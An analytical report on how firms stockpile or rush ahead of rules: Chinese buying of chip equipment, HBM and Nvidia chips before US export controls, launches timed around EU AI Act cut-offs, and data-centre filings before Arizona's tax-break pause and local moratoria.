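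The two motives overlap, since many machines that make 28-nanometre chips can also help make 7-nanometre ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC buildings connected by an automated track that carries wafers between them. One building made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other could still import equipment to make older chips. So even a factory that is truly expanding its older production acquires machines it could later use for AI chips. Fear of losing foreign supplies may also have encouraged China to build more of these factories, in which case some of the expansion was itself a response to expected restrictions.

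### Equipment purchases since 2024

The buying continued after the Dutch deadline. SemiAnalysis estimated in October 2024 that a network of chipmakers linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, up 27%. The network had bought almost nothing in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest customer by 2024. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

Buyers also took advantage of differences between countries' rules. SemiAnalysis's 2025 report says that when the United States tightens its controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later, if at all. Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of machines, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. American firms lose the sales, but China still gets the equipment. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026, in an examination of the memory controls, that China still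 provided 45% of the revenue of Tokyo Electron, a leading Japanese supplier.

The memory maker CXMT bought several years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, according to Patel and colleagues. The United States left CXMT off the list that December, apparently after Japanese lobbying. The new controls on equipment for making HBM still applied to the company, so the United States did gain something from the round as a whole. But CXMT had stockpiled machines for fear of a listing, and without one there was no delay from it to offset those purchases. BIS reportedly considered listing CXMT again in May 2025 and seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks.

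Those talks created another known deadline. In November 2025 BIS suspended for one year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. The subsidiaries could keep buying controlled technology during the suspension and knew when it was due to end. They had a longer and clearer warning than memory buyers had in 2024, but there is no estimate of how much anyone bought because of it.

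### Stocks of inputs and stocks of machines

Buying a long-lived machine just before a ban preserves much more future output than buying a memory stack, which can be used in only one AI chip. A machine also tends to become obsolete more slowly. Huawei's accounts spread the cost of machinery over up to ten years and the cost of electronic equipment over up to five. Slower obsolescence lowers the carrying cost, and in the stockpiling formula, halving that cost doubles how far ahead it is worth buying.

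Older machines can also remain useful after better ones appear. Patel and colleagues argue that restrictions on the newest equipment for assembling HBM will achieve little, because manufacturers can run older systems more slowly without adding much to the cost. Chinese toolmakers can copy foreign machines, too. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes factories that install a Chinese tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both to improve the Chinese version.

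However, a machine is useful only as part of a production line. A chipmaker with spare lithography machines but too few etching tools can't expand, much as Huawei couldn't finish phones without processors. Foreign governments also keep some influence over a machine after delivery, unlike a memory stack in a Chinese warehouse, because parts and service often come from the company that sold the machine.

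Suppose a chipmaker buys 20 extra machines before a ban, and each can run for ten years. Together they could provide 200 machine-years of production. If a later ban on parts and service stops them all after six months, the chipmaker gets only 10 machine-years. Stockpiling an extra year's supply of parts would raise that to 30, assuming the chipmaker's own engineers can do the repairs.

The six-month figure in this example comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in 2024 that a full American ban on equipment sales and service could leave existing Chinese factories severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within that time. This judgement about an untried policy assumes that Dutch and Japanese companies would also stop providing service and that Chinese firms could not replace them quickly. American citizens and companies already could not service restricted equipment, but SMIC had kept making advanced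 chips.

AI Frontiers recommends that the United States press the Netherlands to ban service on all ASML lithography machines in China. Chinese chipmakers have long prepared for such a ban. In 2020 SMIC bought more machines than it needed that year, along with over a year's worth of the parts that wear out, according to KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*. It also worked with other Chinese chipmakers to set up a shared warehouse of parts. Months of public negotiation over a ban would give Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile more parts.

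## How long a stockpile lasts and what the restriction still achieves

The simplest estimate of how long a stockpile lasts is its size divided by monthly use. Growing demand and competition from rivals who can still buy better chips both shorten that time.

### Calculating the delay

Let *Q* be the stock, *u* the yearly rate of use when the ban takes effect, and *g* the continuous rate at which use grows. The stock then lasts

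ln(1 + *gQ*/*u*) / *g*

years. If use doubles every year, *g* is 0.69 and a year's supply lasts about nine months.

Old chips lose value relative to new ones, which matters to a firm that has to keep up with rivals. If the rivals' hardware improves by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for performance per dollar, the firm must put more and more old chips to work each month to keep pace. This adds 0.40 to *g*, so the year's supply lasts only about eight months. A firm that only wants to keep its existing services running can ignore this adjustment.

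Running out of memory also has a different effect from running out of finished chips. A chipmaker without memory has to stop production, but a company that has installed its last spare Nvidia chip can still train models at the same scale, though it can't expand without another source of supply.

### Huawei's memory stock

Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and each stockpiled memory stack holds 16, so every chip needs eight stacks. The seven million Samsung stacks that SemiAnalysis believes reached China around the December 2024 deadline could equip 875,000 chips. But some chips fail when the manufacturer joins the processor and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% work, which lowers the total to 700,000, while AI Frontiers assumes 70%, or about 610,000.

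Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The market research firm IDC later put the year's total at about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If the other Ascends were older 910Bs, which need four memory stacks each, and 80% of packages worked, Huawei would have used about 7.3 million stacks in 2025. At that rate, a stockpile of seven million would have lasted eleven and a half months.

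Huawei did not get all the memory, but it also had stacks from earlier shipments. Epoch AI starts from the full 13 million that China obtained and assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

| Huawei's memory | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Share of the 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, late 2024 to end of 2025 | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After packaging losses, the remaining memory could equip 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory met some of Huawei's needs in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. That would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. At 610,000 chips a year, the stockpile would have lasted until mid-June 2026 without the smuggled memory and until mid-September with it.

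This calculation is weakened by uncertainty about how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. If Huawei made only 300,000 in 2025, it would have started 2026 with enough memory for 590,000 more, nearly a full year's supply at the planned rate.

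The same figures can be used to estimate how much memory Huawei gained from the four-week grace period. If all seven million stacks shipped during those weeks, an immediate ban would have denied Huawei the memory for 560,000 910Cs, or about 11 months' production. If Samsung spread the shipments over the whole quarter, Huawei would have lost the memory for about 190,000, or less than four months' production.

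### What happened when the stocks ran down

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that China would run short of foreign memory by the end of that year. Using a later model, Epoch AI projected that the stock would run out during 2026.

By September 2026 the shortage was clear. Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, to more than 250,000 yuan, 20–50% above its quotes two months earlier. The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Memory was scarce worldwide, so prices would probably have risen even without export controls. But Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the foreign price for memory on the grey market, which they would have had little reason to do if they had plenty of suitable memory.

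Chinese suppliers were not ready to fill the gap. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that CXMT would begin limited production of an advanced type of HBM by the end of the year, although only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. As late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

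Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nevertheless make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Half of them are a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity. The other 750,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and 430,000 of those depend on the old stock and on memory smuggled in 2025. Production of chips with HBM would fall slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025. The fall could be larger, because the estimate includes 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese-made HBM.

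The stockpiled memory has also become less useful. Epoch AI notes that the 950DT needs a newer type, so Huawei can use the old stacks only in older designs.

Huawei had a second stock, the 2.9 million Ascend processor dies it obtained from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected these to run out by about June 2026, but thought this would matter less because SMIC would by then have enough capacity to replace them. Huawei has since shrunk the dies in its chips from about 665 square millimetres to 400. Epoch AI attributes this to SMIC's process producing more defects, which ruin a larger share of big dies. A stock that lasts until a domestic supplier is ready can let a company avoid the effects of a restriction entirely, and Huawei's stock of processor dies came much closer to doing so than its stock of memory did.

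Stockpiled equipment could also keep memory production going for a time. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through 2026 or 2027, after which it will find it harder to expand production or move to newer types.

### What Chinese firms said about their Nvidia chips

Tencent has repeatedly said that it has enough Nvidia chips to keep training its models. After the October 2023 rule, its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough H800s to develop its main model for "at least a couple more generations" (South China Morning Post, *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). In May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, he said it had enough chips to train "a few more generations" (Nikkei Asia, *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*). In August he again said that Tencent had enough chips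 for training (Li 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*).

By November 2025, however, Lau was telling analysts that a chip shortage was holding back Tencent's cloud business. The company was keeping chips for itself that it would otherwise have rented to customers, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. This need not contradict his earlier statements, which were about training. A firm short of chips will protect its most valuable work, so it can have enough for training while turning cloud customers away. Lau also had reason to reassure investors, and a "generation" of models has no fixed length and requires no fixed amount of computing.

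After the H20 restriction, other industry executives told the Financial Times that they had enough Nvidia chips to continue AI development without interruption until early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. They expected switching to other chips to take about three months.

They probably did not have that many unused chips. The restriction came 38 weeks before the start of 2026. At the 2024 rate of about 19,000 H20s a week, they would have needed about 720,000 chips to last that long, nearly four times the largest surplus estimated from Nvidia's delivery figures for early 2025. The executives may have meant that the chips they had already installed could support their plans until 2026.

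The estimate was roughly right about when supplies would tighten, though Tencent's cloud customers felt the shortage sooner. In July 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) described H20s as increasingly hard to find, partly because Beijing had urged companies not to use them. In a survey covered by the article, 60 Chinese executives planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30%.

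### DeepSeek's early chips

DeepSeek's models appeared long after the first controls, but it already had access to many Nvidia chips when those controls began. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2020, according to NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025). CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that by mid-2022 only four other Chinese companies had as many, all large technology firms.

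High-Flyer bought the chips two years before the first export control rule, to replace an older computing cluster, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wanted to run larger experiments. The company was probably not anticipating the controls, but the chips became a strategic reserve when the United States stopped further sales.

The company later bought an unknown number of H800s while they were still legal. DeepSeek reported using H800s for 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. Two thousand chips could do that in 58 days. China had legally bought about 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so one of the country's best models needed less than 2% of them for its final training run. The experiments before that run would have needed more.

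DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 27 months after the first controls. For the first 12 of those months, Chinese firms could still buy H800s. CSIS reports that US officials understood by December 2022 that these sales were undermining the policy, but the government didn't stop them until October 2023. The remaining 15 months show how long developers can keep making progress with chips they already own. CSIS therefore attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of a flawed first rule.

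A strong model released a year or two after a restriction is poor evidence that the restriction has failed, because the model may have been trained on chips bought before the rule. A restriction can take a long time to affect new models even if nobody stockpiled on purpose.

DeepSeek eventually needed more than its early chips. Liang said in 2024 that its problem "has never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips" (quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*). The company tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In February 2026, a US official said DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips (Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026)). The official did not say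 how the government knew. If the claim is true, DeepSeek relied more on evading the controls than on old stock to train that model.

DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, mainly to run models rather than train them, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

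### Two views of the same stockpile

Critics of how the United States introduced its controls emphasise what China gained from the delay. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, treats Huawei's stockpiling of processors and memory as part of a wider pattern of failure. AI Frontiers calls for future controls to come with as little notice as possible, even if some allies have not agreed to them first. A late restriction can also be weaker, since Huawei's stockpile supported its production while CXMT was preparing to make its own memory.

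Patel and colleagues are just as critical of the notice period, but they conclude that the controls worked. They estimate that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had been able to buy enough memory. Its stockpile of 13 million memory stacks was enough for only about 1.3 million of the chips after packaging losses.

The figure of five million is probably too high, because it would have taken 40 million stacks, which Huawei would have struggled to buy during a worldwide shortage. But even if Huawei could have made only 2.5 million, the ban would have prevented more production in 2026 alone than the stockpile made possible.

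These positions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The notice period gave Huawei up to 11 months more production than an immediate ban would have, but the controls still left it with much less memory than it would have had without them.

### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. The count is based on peak speed, so it undervalues inference chips such as the H20.

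| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

The Nvidia chips that firms stockpiled just before the H20 restriction contributed very little. Even the largest plausible surplus, 185,000 H20s, equals about 28,000 H100s, or 1% of the total. Stockpiled memory mattered far more. Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and much of that output depended on foreign memory. A quarter is an upper limit on the memory stockpile's contribution, since Huawei would have bought some of the memory without any threat of controls.

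Rental and smuggling are the most uncertain rows. ChinaTalk's range for rental is 600,000 to 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Either rental or smuggling could easily have added more compute than the memory stockpile did, so analysts who credit stockpiling for China's progress may be overlooking larger gaps in the controls.

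Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud, though ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of their distance from China. Distance should matter little when all the chips in a run are in the same data centre. A company cannot stockpile rented computing time as it can chips, so renters are more exposed to a sudden rule. In November 2026, after the United States restricted overseas rental, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

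Several measures suggest that compute is scarce in China despite these sources. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes that share as falling. Heavy spending by American companies would have reduced China's share even without controls, so comparing supply with demand is a more direct test of scarcity. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the 2026 supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million and demand at more than five million, though it does not explain how it measured demand.

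Huawei also remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made HBM, that share could stay at around 1% through 2028.

The evidence from models is harder to interpret. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of early 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, so the controls had not yet opened a large gap. Patel and colleagues argued later in 2025 that a lack of compute had delayed DeepSeek's next models and kept Alibaba and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, from building large models that handle both images and text. These claims are consistent with the controls taking effect after a delay, but model releases also depend on research and talent, and outsiders rarely know which chips a developer used.

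### Looking for the slump

A ban hides the slump that normally follows a rush of early purchases, but the slump might still show up in purchases the ban allows. A firm with a large stock of Nvidia chips could put off buying domestic chips or new servers until its stock ran low.

Tencent's capital expenditure fell in the third quarter of 2025, probably because it could not get the chips it wanted rather than because it was drawing on a large reserve. Spending was 24% lower than a year earlier and 32% lower than in the previous quarter, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*. Lau reported a chip shortage for the same quarter, and a company with a large reserve would not need to turn customers away.

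Prices also help distinguish the two explanations. When buyers have large stocks, demand is weak and prices tend to fall, whereas a shortage raises them. The Chinese price increases of 2026 therefore point to a shortage.

Customs records are a poor guide to chip purchases. A drop in Korean memory exports to China after December 2024 would reflect the ban itself. Traders can also send restricted goods through other countries, so a fall in direct shipments after a new rule could mean that buyers had changed routes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

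Chipmaking machines offer a better test, because China can still import many of them legally. Epoch AI's study of Huawei gives relevant sales figures only for Besi, a Dutch company whose chip-bonding machines are not subject to export controls. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of its sales between January and June 2025, and for 45% by the final quarter. But Besi had reported weak Chinese demand throughout 2024, so buyers had probably not stockpiled its machines and there was little reason to expect a slump. CXMT's orders for the types of machine it bought in bulk in 2024 would be a more useful measure. If those purchases covered its needs through 2026 or 2027, its orders for the types it can still import should stay low until then and recover afterwards.

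## Releasing AI products and starting projects before a rule applies

When a law exempts products launched before a cut-off date, a company that launches just in time can keep selling its product for years, whereas a chip stockpile eventually runs out. The European Union's AI Act contains several such dates. In the United States, data-centre developers have faced similar cut-offs for tax breaks and building permits, and official records in Arizona show a clear rush to beat one.

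### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Article 111 covers products already on the market, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the current wording beside the original.

One exemption covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, summarise their training data and follow a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

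The exemption for high-risk systems is more generous. These systems include software used in hiring, education or migration decisions, and AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products. A system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules apply to its category is exempt unless its maker later changes its design significantly. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's outright bans apply to both old and new systems.

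Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that lawfully puts a single unit on the EU market before the cut-off can keep selling other units of the same type and model. An AI company therefore needs only one early customer to protect all its later sales of that design. In the 2006 rush to buy trucks, by contrast, factories had to build every exempt truck before the deadline, so their capacity limited the rush.

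The exemption also gives companies a reason not to change a product's design. Suppose a company finds a way to reduce errors in its recruitment software, but the fix would count as a significant change. Making the fix would subject the whole product to the high-risk rules, so the company may choose a smaller fix or none.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU published the final law on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

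| Product | Original cut-off date | Current cut-off date | Benefit of launching earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | None | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless significantly changed |
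| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless significantly changed |

The change in the last row also extends the exemption to systems launched just before the rules start. Under the original Act, the rules for AI inside regulated products started on 2 August 2027, a year after the cut-off. A company could launch such a system during that year, but it would have had to comply once the rules started. The Omnibus delayed the rules by one year and the cut-off by two, so the two dates now coincide.

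The objection to combining a delay with an exemption is that any high-risk system launched during the extra months can become exempt and stay exempt, rather than just having to comply later. If two companies start selling similar recruitment software, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second has to pay for a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements.

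In reply, the European Union points out that the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. Keeping the August 2026 date would have made companies pay much more to meet rules that nobody had fully explained. This is a good reason to postpone the rules, but a weaker one for exempting existing systems indefinitely. The EU could have given those systems a later deadline, as it did for general-purpose models. But retrofitting old products is expensive, and software that changes often may lose its exemption quickly.

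According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the rules to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but they also have longer to arrange a launch just before it.

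The rule on marking artificial content had the shortest grace period. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a system launched before 2 August 2026 had four months to comply, while one launched on or after that day had none. The final law appeared only nine days before the cut-off, but companies could anticipate it because the Commission and the Council had both proposed a grace period of six months and the Parliament one of three, as Cuatrecasas notes. A company planning a mid-August launch had some reason to bring it forward. A company planning a November launch could gain at most a few weeks without marking by doing so.

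### Model releases around August 2025

If developers of general-purpose models rushed to beat the 2025 cut-off, launches should cluster just before 2 August and thin out afterwards. These are some of the best-known releases within four weeks of that date.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google |
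| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 5 August | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek |

Four of the eight releases came before the cut-off and four after, so the list shows no bunching. OpenAI released GPT-5, the most anticipated of the eight, five days after the cut-off. If the exemption had been worth much to OpenAI, the company would have had a strong reason to launch a week earlier.

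The test is weak, though. With only eight releases, at least six would fall before the date about one time in seven by chance, so even a lopsided result would have meant little. The count also depends on which models are included. Without Deep Think, Opus 4.1 and V3.1, which were versions of models already on sale, it is three before and two after.

Developers also time releases for reasons unrelated to regulation. They launch when training and testing are finished, when a rival has just launched, or when a conference will bring publicity. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 around the time of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference.

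AI releases shortly before a rule takes effect can have other causes. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and from 1 January 2026 the law required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models between 17 November and 11 December. OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3, which explains more simply than the law why GPT-5.2 followed it so quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also had little to gain from releasing before the law applied, because they already published safety reports with their main models.

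Release dates alone cannot establish that a developer hurried a release because of a rule. Internal launch schedules, or statements from people who worked on the release, would be much better evidence.

### Why the exemption may be worth little to frontier developers

A developer gets the full benefit of a two-year exemption only if the product stays in use for two years. Suppose a developer moves a model's release from September to July 2025 to escape the new duties, then replaces the model after six months. The replacement has to comply from its first day, so the developer needs the documents and procedures by January 2026. The early release postpones that work by about four months, but the developer gives up two months of testing.

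The Commission also could not yet impose penalties for breaches in August 2025, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later, by which time a model with a six-month life would have left the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on meeting the new duties, but Meta refused.

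The exemption may last longer for a developer that keeps improving one model, because guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as the same model when its developer trains it further. A company could therefore release updates to a model from early 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply. This makes the exemption more valuable, but it also gives companies that already had a suitable model on sale less reason to rush.

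A rush is more likely with high-risk systems, because companies can sell a hospital device or a recruitment tool for years with few changes, and its exemption has no fixed end. The cut-offs for these systems are one to two years away, so any rush would probably come in late 2027 and mid-2028.

Rules elsewhere have given developers different incentives. China's rules on public chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023 and made approval the main obstacle to a launch. After receiving approval, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines, which removed much of the reason to act before then.

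### Products withheld from Europe

Some companies have responded to European rules by holding products back. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhone users got the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulators there were too unpredictable. Its main dispute with the regulators was over training AI on Europeans' posts.

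Both cases show that a large company will sometimes give up European sales for months until it knows what regulators will accept. Neither is good evidence about the AI Act, though, because both companies were mainly worried about other laws.

The AI Act's exemptions increase the disadvantages of this kind of waiting. Only a launch in the EU counts towards an exemption, so a developer that released a model in the United States in July 2025 and in Europe that October got no extra time. A company unsure about European rules has to weigh the risk of launching too early against losing exempt status.

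### Arizona's rush for tax breaks

The best-measured rush was in Arizona. Since 2013 the state had exempted data centres from sales tax on equipment if their developers invested enough. Governor Katie Hobbs proposed ending the programme in January 2026, and on 9 June Republican leaders announced a budget deal that would close it to new applicants for three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026). Hobbs signed the budget on 13 June, and the last day to apply was 30 June. Advisers publicised the deadline, including KPMG (2026) in a notice that month.

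The state received 113 applications for data center tax breaks between 15 and 30 June, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026).

Applications had averaged fewer than ten a year over the long run. At that rate, the three-year pause would have blocked about 29, and the rush was nearly four times that number. Early filing alone could explain the rush only if demand had recently risen to four times the long-run average and almost every future applicant had filed early. Demand may have risen that much, because data-centre construction has boomed, but the published totals are not broken down by year.

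Many of the applications may never lead to a building. Russell Smoldon, a lobbyist for the data-centre industry, told Axios that close to half probably came from existing facilities that wanted to expand. He thought most of the others came from landowners with no tenants or firm plans, and he attributed the surge partly to "a little bit of panic". The governor's spokesperson argued that nobody would decide to build a data centre just because the pause was coming. Both had reason to play down the rush, because a large rush would make the industry look greedy and the governor's policy look weak.

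The programme's terms support them, however. A developer gets the tax break only by investing $50 million within five years, or $25 million in smaller counties. An application therefore commits a developer to little. It costs little compared with a data centre, and the developer can let it lapse.

The state had approved 83 of the first 123 applicants, according to Copper Courier's *Data center developers rush for Arizona tax breaks before three-year moratorium*. In November, the local site Focal News reported a much higher rate for the new applicants. Its article *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) reports that 107 were approved before the pause began. The state had 60 days to decide each case, so it is unlikely to have approved nearly all of them within two weeks. The site may have confused applications with approvals.

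If the state approves most of them, the pause could save less than the $57 million Hobbs promised. The tax breaks usually last ten years and can last twenty, so developers who applied in June 2026 may still be using them long after the pause ends.

### Permits before local moratoria

Many local governments have paused data center construction itself, rather than a subsidy as Arizona did. More than 100 had done so in the year to May 2026 (Troutman, 2026). By October, nearly 500 had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

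These measures often exempt projects that have already reached a certain stage. Charlotte's 150-day pause exempted developments with valid building permits and completed applications (The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026)). In Illinois, the City of Aurora's *City Council Set To Discuss Potential Moratorium* described a similar exemption for applications completed before the ordinance took effect. A developer who hears that a council is considering such a measure therefore has a reason to complete an application before it takes effect.

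Even when a moratorium doesn't protect a project, state law can, by giving the developer "vested rights" to build under the old rules. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* explains that in some states a complete application or a permit is enough, while others require official approval and substantial spending in reliance on it. Developers have a reason to file early in both groups of states, but in the second they also have a reason to spend early, which makes a rush more expensive and leads to more actual construction.

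According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a North Carolina developer claims to have spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre after Chatham County issued a zoning permit. The developer is relying on that spending to argue in court that the county's later moratorium cannot stop the project.

Lawyers openly advise clients to act before the rules change. When Prince William County in Virginia planned to end automatic approval of data centres in some areas, Venable's *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026) warned that the chance to preserve building rights "will close quickly". The firm was also lobbying the county to exempt projects that filed site plans before the change took effect. This shows that developers knew filing early was valuable, but it doesn't show how many did so.

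It is hard to tell from a single case whether a company hurried to beat a rule. Microsoft's application for a 385,000-square-foot data centre in Aurora, Colorado, entered review hours before the city voted for a pause, according to Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). Plans for a building of that size take months to prepare, so Microsoft may have hurried only the last step, or nothing at all.

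Filing early does not always exempt a project from a new rule. Troutman notes that Oldham County, Kentucky, drafted an exemption for applications already submitted but removed it from the final ordinance. In March 2025 Loudoun County, Virginia, the hub of the American data-centre industry, ended automatic approvals but exempted certain applications submitted before 12 February (McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*). Developers who filed in the five weeks before the vote were too late for the exemption.

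Governments may later reconsider an exemption. Loudoun exempted 23 unbuilt data centres from its new hearings, but two supervisors later proposed requiring hearings for them too. The board feared lawsuits, so it delayed its vote and asked the county attorney to review the plan, according to Fox 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

In November 2026 the county went further and paused approvals of data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026). Developers may have expected the pause, because several counties in nearby Maryland had adopted their own by July (Venable, *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, 2026). Comparing Loudoun's monthly filings before the vote with those of counties that were not considering a pause would be a good test of whether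 developers rushed to file.

So far the moratoria have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that 2.3 gigawatts of capacity has been held up, while developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Exemptions for projects already under way could explain part of this, but many of the places that passed bans may never have had a data centre planned.

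## Training faster before a pause or speed limit

A company that rushes to release a product before a rule takes effect has usually already finished the underlying model. Some proposed restrictions would apply earlier in development, by pausing the training of more capable models or limiting how quickly AI can help build its successors. Announcing such a restriction might lead laboratories to speed up the research it is meant to slow.

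### The argument and its conditions

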